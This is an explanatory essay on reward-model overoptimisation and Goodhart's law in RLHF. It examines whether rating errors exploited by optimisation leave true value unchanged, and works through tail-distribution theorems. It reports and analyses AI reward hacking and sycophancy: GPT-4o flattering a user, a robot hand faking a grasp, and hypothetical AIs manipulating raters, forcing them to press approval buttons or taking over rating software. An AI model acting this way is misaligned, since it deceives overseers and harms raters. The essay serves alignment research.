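# Whether optimising for ratings selects errors that leave true value unchanged

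## A rating as true value plus error

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mostly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when they want something that no program can measure directly, such as a helpful answer or a sound research plan. They collect ratings from people, or from a second model that predicts what people would prefer, and adjust the system to raise those ratings. The method became widely known with OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as now one step in a longer training process.

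A rating can go up because the outputs improve or because they pick up some feature that raters mistake for quality. Lambert gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which responded with admiration to a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". He thinks preference data can reinforce this sort of behaviour when it gives more weight to being supportive than accurate.

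The effect of such mistakes on real quality is not obvious. One view, from 2023, is that the features that most inflate a rating probably have very little effect on quality, good or bad. Testing that view requires some notation and some knowledge of how training uses ratings.

### Value, rating and error

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post of May 2023 about how hard to optimise a flawed measurement, supplies three letters. V is the true value of an output: how good it really is by the standard that the rating ought to track. U is the rating, the score that a person or a model gives the output. X is the rating error, the rating minus the true value, so that

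U = V + X.

A positive X means the rater overrated the output. In the post's application, V is the quality of a plan for making AI safe, U is the rating a human evaluator gives the plan, and X is the evaluator's error.

The equation assumes nothing about the world. Subtraction defines X, so any output with a V and a U has some X that makes the sum come out, whether the rater is careful, tired or bribed. When a reader took the addition for a substantive assumption, one of the post's authors replied that it was "more of a notational or definitional choice". (The post does concede that X might be an unnatural thing to single out, if what the world really contains is just pairs of values and ratings.)

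Any claim about how the error X behaves adds an assumption. A strong one is that X and the true value V are independent, meaning that knowing one gives you no information about the other. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation, which only rules out a straight-line trend.

Whether error is independent of true value depends partly on the units of the rating. If a rater ranks outputs perfectly but gives two points of rating for every point of value, then U = 2V and the error X equals V, so error rises with value despite the perfect ranking. The post avoids this by rescaling the rating so that V has a coefficient of 1, and any claim that error and value are independent assumes some such rescaling.

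Now take three invented answers to the same question.

| Answer | True value V | Rating error X | Rating U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and right | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Polished and right | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Polished and wrong | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The polished wrong answer gets the highest rating. Polishing the right answer raises its rating by 1 point and leaves its value unchanged, so the added error is neutral. Compared with the polished right answer, the polished wrong answer has an error 6 points larger and a value 5 points lower, so its rating is 1 point higher. Since both answers are polished, the difference comes from a mistake that the rater missed or even took for a strength. Polish can therefore be harmless even when the answer with the largest error is the worst one.

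### How a reward model learns to rate

People are too slow and too expensive to rate every output from a training run. Developers therefore train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then use it as the training target.

The data are comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this is often much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. They give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on answers from several language models, in which the question was whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, added that political positions change, and suggested checking recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

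To build the reward model, developers usually take a trained language model, remove its final output layer and put in a layer that returns a single number, the score r. A formula known as the Bradley-Terry model links scores to choices:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the model gives each an even chance of being chosen. If one leads by 1, its chance is about 73%, and if it leads by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice, so it is about 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3 and about 3.05 when it trails by 3.

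The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves the fit unchanged. A reward model's zero point is therefore a convention, and the size of X for a single answer means nothing until someone chooses that point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift each of their reward models so that the model they start optimising from has an average score of 0.

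The comparisons also don't record the reason for each choice. GPT-4's answer about South Africa was the correct one, but it was also longer and more cautious, so an annotator who cared only about length would have chosen it too. Many pairs together can separate these features if they include enough long, wrong answers that lost. Otherwise, the reward model may reward length.

It follows that X has two parts when a reward model does the rating:

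X = (reward model's rating − people's rating) + (people's rating − V).

A reward model can mispredict how people would rate an output, and those ratings can themselves be wrong. Gao and colleagues study only the gap between a reward model and the process that labels its training data. They list the gap between the labels and what people intend as the main limitation of their work. Their example of this second gap is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

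### Three ways of pushing ratings up

Optimisation pressure is how strongly someone selects or trains outputs for a high rating. The literature on rating error applies it in three ways, all starting from a base model, which is a model not yet optimised for the rating.

The simplest way to optimise for ratings is to set a threshold t, draw outputs from the base model, and keep only those rated t or higher. Raising t increases the optimisation pressure. Hardly anyone trains a language model this way, but the method is easy to analyse mathematically, and the 2023 post uses it to model optimisation in general. The post lists this as one of its two really strong assumptions, and the other is independence.

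People use best-of-n, which is close to a threshold. The base model generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The base model does not change.

Reinforcement learning changes the model. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often one called proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely next time, over many rounds. Left to run freely this can go wrong. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may drift far from where it started and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. So developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting and maximise

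average rating − τ × KL(optimised model ‖ base model),

where τ sets the price of moving away. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations use a penalty of this kind as of 2026.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each output, take the logarithm of the ratio between its new probability and its old one, then average over the outputs of the new model. Two identical distributions have a KL divergence of zero. Making an output common that the base model almost never produced costs a great deal. As a yardstick, keeping only the top 1% of outputs makes each survivor a hundred times more likely than before, so the KL divergence is log 100, about 4.6. For best-of-n, if no two outputs tie, it is

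log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to 3.6 for n = 100 and about 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. They also found that reinforcement learning uses up far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation. KL divergence is thus a fair gauge of pressure within one method and a poor one for comparing methods. The penalty bought less than one might hope, too. In their experiments, where a large reward model stood in for true value, it worked like stopping the training early and did not raise the value reached at a given KL divergence, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings.

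All three methods can run on the three invented answers. Suppose the base model gives each answer a third of the time. For reinforcement learning, the best trade-off between rating and penalty comes from multiplying each answer's base probability by e^(U/τ) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one.

| Method | Average rating | Share of wrong answers | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
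| Base model | 9.0 | 33% | 6.3 |
| Threshold at a rating of 9 | 9.5 | 50% | 5.5 |
| Best of 4 | 9.8 | 80% | 4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, τ = 5 | 9.1 | 40% | 6.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, τ = 1 | 9.6 | 67% | 4.7 |

Every method in the table raises the rating and lowers the value. The stage of optimisation where this happens is called overoptimisation. In this toy case it begins at once because of the numbers chosen. If the rater had noticed the mistake and given the wrong answer a 7, every method would have raised both the rating and the value. The methods use only U, so whether they raise the value depends on which outputs have high U.

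### Goodhart's law

The general worry predates RLHF. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

That covers several different failures. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four of them in his post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) developed them further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The two basketball examples below come from *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of that work.

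- Regressional: whoever selects for a high U selects for X as well as for V, so the winner's value tends to fall short of its rating. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer would probably play worse than the best player, who is several inches shorter.
- Extremal: outputs with a very high U may lie in a region where the usual relation between U and V no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
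- Causal: someone raises U by a route that does not pass through V. A teacher who alters the test scores raises the scores, and the pupils have learned nothing more.
- Adversarial: another agent, with a goal of its own, arranges for U to be high where that suits the agent. When the British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras, people supposedly bred cobras to collect it.

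Garrabrant calls the regressional kind by far the most benign and the hardest to avoid, since it appears whenever measure and goal are not exactly the same. If it is the only problem, he says, you should still pick the option with the highest rating but expect to be a little disappointed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likewise treats it as the easiest kind to beat, because you can use Bayes' rule to work out how much of a high rating is likely to be noise. How safe this is depends on how often very large errors occur. The mathematics in the 2023 post covers only the regressional case, with X independent of V. The three invented answers do not fit that pattern, because the highest-rated one is the worst.

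The same feature can fall under more than one heading. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better throughout the range the annotators saw, while the reward model keeps rewarding length far beyond that range. That case is extremal. Alternatively, informative answers may just tend to be long, so the reward model learns to reward length and gets padding. That case is causal. X goes up in both cases, but the effect on V is unclear, because padding might waste a minute of the reader's time or hide the one sentence that mattered.

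In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. An error can also accompany a real improvement. For example, a rater may give a thorough answer too much credit, but its thoroughness may still make it better. When an optimiser raises ratings, does the error it exploits leave true value unchanged, lower it, or accompany an increase in it?

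## The argument that the largest rating errors leave value alone

The argument that the largest rating errors leave value unchanged comes from the comments under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post Drake Thomas published on LessWrong on 9 May 2023. The post outlines theorems about ratings whose error is independent of true value and leaves the proofs to a sequel. It states that real errors won't be independent. The forum user rotatingpaguro, in comments collected as *All of rotatingpaguro's Comments + Replies*, asked why anyone should expect even approximate independence.

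Rotatingpaguro had looked for a reason to expect the error to be independent of V and found only one, which fails under strong optimisation. If something disturbs a complex system only slightly, a linear formula describes the result well, because almost any curve looks straight over a short stretch. The rating then splits into a sum of parts, and a careful analyst can keep accounting for parts until the remainder is independent of V. But strong optimisation pushes outputs far from where they started, so the linear formula no longer applies. Rotatingpaguro added that any weaker substitute for independence would face the same question of what realistic situation produces it.

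Thomas expected similar results to hold under much weaker assumptions. One of the post's authors then offered a reason for independence itself.

### The argument in four steps

He starts by treating a rating as somebody's best estimate of value, so the difference between the two is worth studying, just as statisticians study the residuals of a forecast. A solution to the shutdown problem (how to build an AI that lets people switch it off) raises the human overseer's rating of a safety plan and also makes the plan good. Sophisticated words and an optimistic tone raise the rating without making the plan better.

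When rotatingpaguro pressed him, he added that he expected the properties behind a very high X to be things like being very persuasive, or something that "tricks the human into typing a very large number into the rating box". He thought these wouldn't affect V much, because a property that makes someone approve irrationally is probably optimised for doing that, and it would be odd if it also had a huge effect on V in either direction.

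Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Some properties of an output raise its rating by making it better, and others raise it without making it better.
2. A property with a very large effect on the error is specialised for producing error, so a large effect on value as well would be a coincidence.
3. Strong optimisation for the rating favours properties with a very large effect on the error.
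4. So outputs with a very high error have about average value.

He applied this only to properties with a large effect on the error. "I believe this less for V," he wrote, meaning that a property that makes a plan extremely good might well affect the error too. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* itself gives one reason for this, which is that more complicated plans probably have larger effects on the world and are also harder to evaluate. He concluded that the paper would probably have to replace independence with the claim about high errors alone.

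The third premise is older than the thread. Arbital, an online encyclopedia, has a page on "Goodhart's Curse", the claim that strong optimisation of an imperfect measure tends to select whatever the measure overrates. This can happen even if the rater is unbiased. Suppose ten plans all have a value of 5, and the rater's error on each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and +3. The plan with the highest error wins, so the rater will overrate the winner by about 2.5 points on average. Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional kind of Goodhart's law rests on the same fact. The post quotes the Arbital page as saying that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way", and presents its theorems as a step towards that.

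Goodhart's Curse implies that the winner's X is probably positive, but implies nothing about its V. The ten plans have equal values only by stipulation. Among the three invented answers that a rater misjudged, the winner was the most overrated and also the worst. If the rater had instead given too much credit for thoroughness, the winner could have been overrated and still better than the rest. The curse applies in all of these cases, and the specialisation premise is supposed to show that we are in the one where the error leaves V unchanged.

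### A condition that runs in one direction

As a formula, the conclusion is

E[V | X = x] ≈ E[V] for large x.

The left-hand side is the average value of the base model's outputs whose error is x, and the right-hand side is the average over all its outputs.

Independence is a much stronger condition, because it requires the whole distribution of values to be the same at every level of error, including the small errors that make up nearly all the data. Suppose raters find the very best plans hard to follow and mark them down by two points. Then knowing that a plan is superb helps predict its error, so independence fails. The one-sided condition can still hold if the plans that mislead a rater into entering an enormous number are of ordinary quality.

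An example shows how the weaker condition can replace independence. Suppose V ranges from 0 to 10 with an average of 5, and we keep only the outputs rated 1,000 or more. Suppose also that most of these survivors have an error of at least 1,000. They would have passed with any value, so knowing that they passed tells us nothing about their value beyond what their error already does, and the condition puts their average value near 5. The remaining survivors have an error between 990 and 1,000 and needed some value to reach the threshold, so their average value could be as high as 10. But if they make up a tenth of the survivors, they can't raise the overall average above about 5.5. This calculation doesn't depend on how raters treat excellent plans in general.

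The argument depends on nearly all the survivors getting through on error alone. Its conclusion is harder to guarantee if V has no upper limit, because a few outputs of enormous value can raise the average substantially. If one survivor in a hundred has a value of 1,000, that survivor alone adds 10 points to the average. Whether such outputs disappear fast enough as the threshold rises depends on how quickly extreme values and extreme errors become rare. The theorems for the independent case depend on this too.

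Thomas thought one might show that optimisation keeps working if very large errors are rare enough at every fixed level of value, though a counterexample in the same thread rules out a simple version of this. His condition is about the errors found among plans of a given value, whereas the neutrality argument is about the value of plans with a given size of error, so settling one question doesn't settle the other.

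### An objection from ellipses

Rotatingpaguro's own instinct was to replace independence with what statisticians call an elliptical distribution. If you plot error against value, the points of equal probability form ellipses. One such family has a probability density proportional to

exp(−(a·x² + b·v²)^c),

where v and x are measured from their averages, a and b set how widely error and value spread, and c sets how quickly extremes become rare. With c = 1 this is the familiar normal distribution, and a smaller c makes extremes more common. Rotatingpaguro admitted that the instinct had little behind it but thought that it assumed less than independence does.

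If the world is like this, optimising for ratings keeps paying. The most probable way to reach a rating of t is the point where the line v + x = t just touches an ellipse, and there

v = t · a / (a + b).

That is also the average value at a rating of t. Suppose errors are typically three times as large as differences in value. Then b = 9a, and every ten extra points of rating bring one extra point of value, however high the rating and whatever c is. With independent errors, a smaller c can change this result completely, because a very high rating then comes almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error.

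The elliptical family satisfies the one-sided condition. The ellipses are symmetric, so for any given error the values above average balance those below, and E[V | X = x] equals E[V] exactly. But with c below 1, the values also scatter more widely as the error grows. Some outputs with a huge error are superb and some are dreadful, and selection for high ratings keeps the superb ones. So even when the average value is ordinary, the neutrality argument works only if the values behind a huge error also stay within their ordinary range, or if something else guarantees that error alone produces the top ratings. The author's premise meets this requirement, since he denied that such properties have huge effects on value in either direction.

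He replied that an elliptical distribution could arise if every property contributed to both X and V, in a mix that varied about evenly across properties, and if the strengths were heavy-tailed. He wasn't sure that this was as natural as independence, because he expected properties that win irrational approval to be specialised. The disagreement is therefore about which properties exist for an optimiser to find.

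### Value and error as two effects of one property

We can model each property of an output as a pair of numbers (v, x), where v is what the property adds to true value and x is what it adds to the rating error. Adding the property to an output raises its rating by v + x. For example, a persuasive tone might be (0, 8) and a working shutdown mechanism (8, 0).

Now suppose that properties of equal strength exist in every direction, so that v² + x² = r² for all of them. If θ is the angle of a property, then v = r·cos θ and x = r·sin θ. The rating gain, r·(cos θ + sin θ), is largest at 45 degrees, where v and x are equal. With r = 10, four of the directions look like this:

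| Direction of the property | v | x | Gain in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure value | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Value and error equally | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Pure error | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Error with equal harm | −7.1 | 7.1 | 0 |

The choice that most raises the rating adds as much value as error. A property that does as much harm as it adds error leaves the rating unchanged, so an optimiser has no reason to select it. The result is similar if an output can combine any number of properties. An optimiser would then select every property with a positive v + x. Half of those properties raise both value and error, a quarter raise value while reducing error, and a quarter raise error while reducing value. The totals of v and x are equal.

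Selecting for ratings therefore doesn't produce neutral errors by itself. If two properties have the same effect on error, the one that also adds value gets the higher rating. If the winning properties turn out to be neutral, that must be because of which properties exist. There may be few strong ones near 45 degrees, or the pure-error ones may be much stronger. In the table, a pure-error property would need a strength above 14.1 to beat the mixed property of strength 10.

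The specialisation premise uses the word "coincidence" to mean that few properties have a large effect on both the error and value. Suppose one property in a thousand has a large effect on the error, one in a thousand has a large effect on value, and the two effects are independent. Then only one in a million has both. An optimiser that can search through millions of properties might still find one. Whether it would beat the most extreme pure trick again depends on how quickly effects become rarer as they get larger.

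The idea that such a property is "optimised for" approval is also ambiguous. If advertisers refine a slogan until it sells and don't care whether the product is any good, they are selecting for x alone, and you would expect the slogan to be specialised. Training on ratings instead selects properties for v + x. The premise is therefore more plausible for tricks that people had already perfected and left in the training data than for tricks that the optimiser discovers by itself.

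### Mistakes about presentation and mistakes about substance

The argument's examples of useless properties all concern presentation or the act of rating. You can make a plan sound more optimistic without changing any of its steps. In that case v is almost automatically close to zero, unless the tone leads someone to act on a bad plan.

Raters also make mistakes about what is good. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue from 2023, discusses a claim by the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A comment under it gives the example of asking people the highest cost worth paying to save one child from leukaemia. The commenter expects that most will say there is no limit, and that an AI that learned this answer would be lethal. A plan that spent everything on one child would have a large x and a very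 negative v, because the spending that pleased such raters would also do the damage.

An error can be predictable and still neutral, as when a rater always adds two points for optimism. Yudkowsky's claim that raters err systematically is therefore compatible with the specialisation premise, but his further claim that perfectly maximising the ratings people give would kill them contradicts it.

The dialogue has some scenarios of that second sort. In one, a powerful AI locks its raters into mechanical suits that make their fingers press the thumbs-up button. In another, which the speaker considers luckier, it takes over the rating software and fills the database with thumbs-up. Both resemble the trick with the very large number and would give superb ratings, but the first is plainly worse for the raters. A trick in a written plan may take only a few sentences, but when a system acts in the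 world, V has to include whatever it does to obtain the rating, so it is much less safe to assume that v is small.

Even where nobody is manipulating anyone, the size of an error is a poor guide to its effect on value. One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* imagines an AI that learns what happiness is from a trillion examples and then optimises hard for it. The participant would be fine with the AI deciding that happy people would be better off as emulations (minds running on computers), but horrified if it produced beings that went through the motions of having fun without experiencing any enjoyment. Training on examples of happy humans might not teach the AI to distinguish these two departures from ordinary life, yet the first is close to neutral and the second destroys nearly everything of value.

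If raters are more easily fooled about some kinds of output than others, the largest errors will cluster in those kinds, which may not have average value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the gap between goal and measure, and that when the tail is long, optimising the measure can work against the goal. If raters were much worse at judging dangerous plans than dull ones, hard selection would favour dangerous plans.

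The very large number is also possible only on a rating scale with no upper limit. Annotators who compare pairs of answers have no way to enter such a number. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a trick that won 999 out of 1,000 comparisons against an otherwise identical answer would give a lead of log 999, or about 6.9 points. A lead of several hundred points would have to come from the way the reward model extrapolates beyond its data. The thread's picture of a rater swayed by clever rhetoric may therefore be wrong for the very largest errors, and a mistake inside a reward model needn't be specialised the way a sales pitch is.

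### Whether the argument is circular

Rotatingpaguro suspected that the authors had assumed independence because it leads to Goodhart's law, which would make the justification circular. The user suggested that they might have meant only to show an example of the law, not to prove that it happens.

The author answered that his assumption was about how persuasive or deceptive properties affect value, not about Goodhart's law. He thought the distinction between proving the law and showing an example of it was hair-splitting, since the authors prove that it follows from certain assumptions, and he had given some justification for those assumptions as well as their limits. He did concede a smaller point, that the authors had used independent errors because they were easier to work with than realistic ones. The proof was already painful, and they wanted to publish and get feedback. He still expected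 the result to be useful, partly because some things are approximately independent and partly because the basic reasons behind the proof carry over to other cases.

He is right that the argument isn't circular. You could test the specialisation premise without optimising anything, by making plans more persuasive and having experts judge whether they had got better or worse. But the only support for it in the thread is a few examples and an intuition. The phrase "for no good reason" also nearly rules out errors that accompany a real gain, because a property that raises the rating for no good reason presumably doesn't improve the plan much. It doesn't rule out harmful errors, which are easy to forget because the examples are about tone and vocabulary.

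### Whether value plus error is the right frame

A commenter under *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* rejected the equation U = V + X, which treats the rating U as the true value V plus an error X. The equation suggests that some of the true value is present in the rating everywhere, but the commenter expected a badly specified rating to lose the value altogether. If the rating and the value are two arbitrary functions, the difference between them can be called an error, but it is computed from the value, so it can't be independent of the value. Where the rating is highest, the difference will probably be large and the value probably won't. On this view, ratings track value in familiar cases more or less by coincidence, and in unfamiliar ones the two are basically unrelated.

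Suppose, for example, that the rating U and the value V are unrelated, each normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Outputs with a rating of 5 have an average value of 0, and so an average error of 5. Optimising for the rating has left value at its average, as expected under the neutrality argument, even though no property here is specialised for anything. But the one-sided condition fails, because outputs with an error of 5 have an average value of −2.5. A large gap between rating and value usually means that the rating is high and the value is low. Selecting for the largest errors therefore picks out different outputs from selecting for the highest ratings, and it lowers average value.

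The outputs' value also depends on which average they return to. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* pictures the search for a good safety plan as drawing a random string of 10,000 bits and keeping it only if a human rates it highly. Almost all such strings are gibberish, so a plan of average value would be worthless. A language model's average plan is at least readable. But if strong optimisation pushes the model towards unfamiliar kinds of output, as the commenter expects, the relevant average is that of those outputs, which could be far below the base model's.

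A co-author replied that independence was probably the post's biggest weakness, but he defended the equation. He argued that the error has a natural meaning when the rating omits part of the value, perhaps because that part never appeared in the training data, or when the rating includes something other than value, such as a way to trick the overseer. He didn't consider two arbitrary functions a very central example. If developers train U to approximate V, he argued, the two will agree because of features in the data rather than by coincidence.

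That is a better answer to the charge of coincidence than to the worry about unfamiliar cases. A rating can reflect a real feature, such as the length of an answer, and still stop tracking value beyond the range that the raters saw. The author allowed that the features might not simply add up or be independent. He thought it should still be possible to prove things from the weaker assumption that the rating is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero at every level of value. If the rating and the value are unrelated functions, even that assumption fails, because the average error at a value of v is −v, so the best outputs are the most underrated.

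## Heavy and light tails and what extreme ratings contain

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* assumes that error is independent of value. Under that assumption, how much of a very high rating is value and how much is error depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly very large errors and very large values become rare. Optimising for ratings raises value without limit under some error distributions and ends up adding none under others, even though error is independent of value in both cases.

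### Normal errors

Independent normal distributions for V and X are one case of the elliptical family above. If both have an average of 0, outputs with a rating of u have an average value of

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Gao and colleagues derive this identity as a model of regressional Goodhart. They show that it also holds approximately if the error is small and bounded instead of normally distributed.

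If V has a standard deviation of 1 and X has a standard deviation of 2, their variances are 1 and 4, and outputs rated 10 have an average value of 2 and an average error of 8. Most of these outputs are close to this split, and only about one in eighty has a value below the average across all outputs.

When error and value are normally distributed, a high rating most likely comes from a mix of both, because each further step from the average reduces the probability by a larger factor. An output that got all 10 points from error would need an error five standard deviations above average. One that got 8 points from error and 2 from value would need an error four standard deviations above average and a value two standard deviations above, which is about twelve times as probable.

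Selecting by rating is an inefficient way to get value. About four outputs in a million have a rating of 10 or more, and selecting equally strictly on V itself would keep only values above 4.5. But Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only problem, value could never fall as the rating rose. In their experiments it did fall, so either their errors had a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart's law applied.

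### One large part instead of two medium ones

A quantity X is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Formally, e^(sx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every s > 0. Power-law tails such as 1/x² and the lognormal distribution meet this condition.

Suppose that V and X are independent, that both are at least 1, and that each exceeds x with probability 1/x². The rating V + X exceeds 100 with probability of about 2 in 10,000, which is about the chance that V exceeds 100 plus the chance that X does. Both parts exceed 50 with probability (1/2,500)², or 1.6 in 10 million. So among outputs rated above 100, fewer than one in a thousand have both parts above 50. In nearly all the others, one part makes up almost all of the rating and the other is about its usual size.

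Here the two tails are equal, so a top-rated output is equally likely to be superb or merely overrated, and the average value of top-rated outputs is still excellent. If extreme value is rarer, so that V exceeds x with probability 1/x⁴, an error above 100 is 10,000 times as common as a value above 100. The average value is then 1.33 across all outputs and only a few hundredths higher among those rated above 100.

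### Two theorems about strict thresholds

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for an optimiser that keeps only outputs rated t or higher. Theorem 5 in their paper concerns heavy-tailed error and has these conditions:

- X and V are independent, and V has a finite average.
- X is subexponential. For large x, the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely to exceed x as one error is. This is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed.
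- V has a much lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, the ratio t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V] as t rises. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, because strong selection does no better than choosing at random.

An output of value v passes the threshold t if its error is at least t − v. Suppose the probability of an error of at least x falls as 1/x², and the threshold is 1,000. An output of value 10 then needs an error of 990, which is only 2% more probable than the error of 1,000 that an output of value 0 needs. Ordinary differences in value therefore barely affect which outputs pass, and the survivors have nearly the same mix of values as the base model's outputs. Outputs with unusually high values also have little effect on the average. Subexponential error makes it very unlikely that a fairly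 large value and a fairly large error combine to pass the threshold, and the condition on V's tail makes outputs that pass on value alone too rare to matter.

That last condition is needed. If X exceeds x with probability 1/x² and V exceeds x with probability 1/x³, outputs of enormous value become a vanishing share of the survivors as the threshold rises, but their values grow just fast enough to offset their increasing rarity. The survivors' average value starts at 1.5 and approaches 3.

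Theorem 6 covers light-tailed error. X and V are again independent, and V has a finite mean and no upper bound. The ratio P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) must go to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors. Under these conditions, E[V | U > t] goes to infinity as t grows, whatever the shape of V's tail.

The proof compares outputs whose value is below some level c with outputs whose value is above c + 1. The worse outputs need at least one more point of error to pass the threshold. With normal errors, that extra point becomes less likely as the threshold rises. If the standard deviation is 1, fewer than 1% of errors above 4 are also above 5, and about one in 40,000 errors above 10 is also above 11. A strict enough threshold therefore removes practically every output with a value below c. This is true for any c, so the average value of the outputs that pass grows without limit as the threshold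 rises.

Exponential tails fall between the two theorems, because each extra point of error reduces the probability by the same factor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that when value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, average value stops changing beyond a certain threshold.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a similar three-way result for best-of-n when value has upper and lower limits. Suppose V is spread evenly from 0 to 10, so that it averages 5:

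| Independent error | Average value as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Approaches 10 |
| Laplace (exponential on both sides), scale 2 | Levels off at 8.1 |
| Laplace, scale 10 | Levels off at 5.8 |
| Power law | Returns to 5 |

These results describe the limit as n grows, and n in practice may be far too small to approach it. Gui and colleagues simulated Student-t errors, which have power-law tails, for n up to 512. With the heaviest-tailed errors, value peaked and then fell. With a much thinner power-law tail (30 degrees of freedom), value was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the starting average too. More generally, they show that a fault affecting only the top fraction δ of outputs has little effect until n is around 1/δ.

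Kwa and colleagues ran a similar simulation with n up to 65,536, in most cases giving value (V) twice the standard deviation of error (X). With normal error, value kept rising as n increased. With lognormal or Student-t error, value peaked at an n of around 100 to 1,000 in five of the six combinations and at a much larger n in the sixth. A rater can therefore look reliable in ordinary use, where most differences in rating reflect differences in value, and still be useless for picking the best of a very large number of candidates.

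### Value never ends below its starting level

Heavy-tailed error can undo everything that optimisation achieved, but if it is independent of value it can't do worse than that. An output of value v passes the threshold with probability

S(v) = P(X ≥ t − v).

Independence means that the errors have the same distribution at every v, so a better output is always at least as likely to pass as a worse one. The change in average value is

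E[V | U ≥ t] − E[V] = Cov(V, S(V)) / E[S(V)],

and the covariance of V with a function that never falls as V rises can't be negative. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* sets this as an exercise for the reader. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n and to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, provided the optimum exists, because both multiply an output's probability by something that increases with its rating.

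Independence can therefore be tested by comparing average value after optimisation with the base model's. In the example with three invented answers, every method of optimisation took average value below the base model's, which independent error could not have done. A decline from a peak is weaker evidence against independence, since heavy-tailed independent error also produces one.

The distinction also affects how to read El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law, which are defined by how rating and value correlate among the top-rated fraction of outputs as that fraction shrinks. In the weak version the correlation goes to zero, and in the strong version it becomes negative. Normally distributed error produces only a very weak version of the law. If the error's standard deviation is a quarter of the value's, the rating remains informative until you select roughly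 the top 1 in 3,000 outputs.

The strong version holds when errors follow a power law and value is bounded. Suppose that errors exceed x with probability proportional to 1/x⁴ and that you keep only outputs rated at least 100. Of the outputs you keep, those with a value of 0 have an average rating of 133.3, and those with a value of 1 have an average of 133.0. The worse outputs needed slightly larger errors to reach 100, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot. A higher rating among the outputs you keep is therefore slight evidence of lower value.

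El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this harmful, and it is, compared with stopping sooner. But in the same example the average value ends up back where it was before any optimisation, so their strong Goodhart's law is compatible with neutral errors. They have to drop independence to get a value that falls without limit. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong version is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, because the gap between measure and goal is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions needed for a better outcome.

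El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest limits on how selective one can safely be. If rating and value have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% can be counterproductive, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures come from cases where value is bounded, so they may not hold generally. When value has a power-law tail of its own, selection can be much stricter before it does harm. In one of their examples, harm began only at about the top 1 in 4 million, although the error's standard deviation was 1/256 of the value's.

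### Tails under a KL penalty

Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues implies that a KL penalty can fail completely to limit errors. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average, any target M, however high, and any budget ε, however small, another distribution has an average above M and a KL divergence from the original below ε.

Making extremely large errors slightly more likely can raise the average rating substantially with very little KL divergence. Suppose errors exceed x with probability 1/x², so that one above a million turns up once in a trillion outputs. If that rises to once in 100,000 and all other outputs keep their old proportions, the average rating rises by 20, because errors above a million average two million. The KL divergence is about 0.00015, compared with 4.6 for keeping only the top 1% of outputs. Making errors above a billion more likely instead can add the same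 20 points with an even smaller KL divergence.

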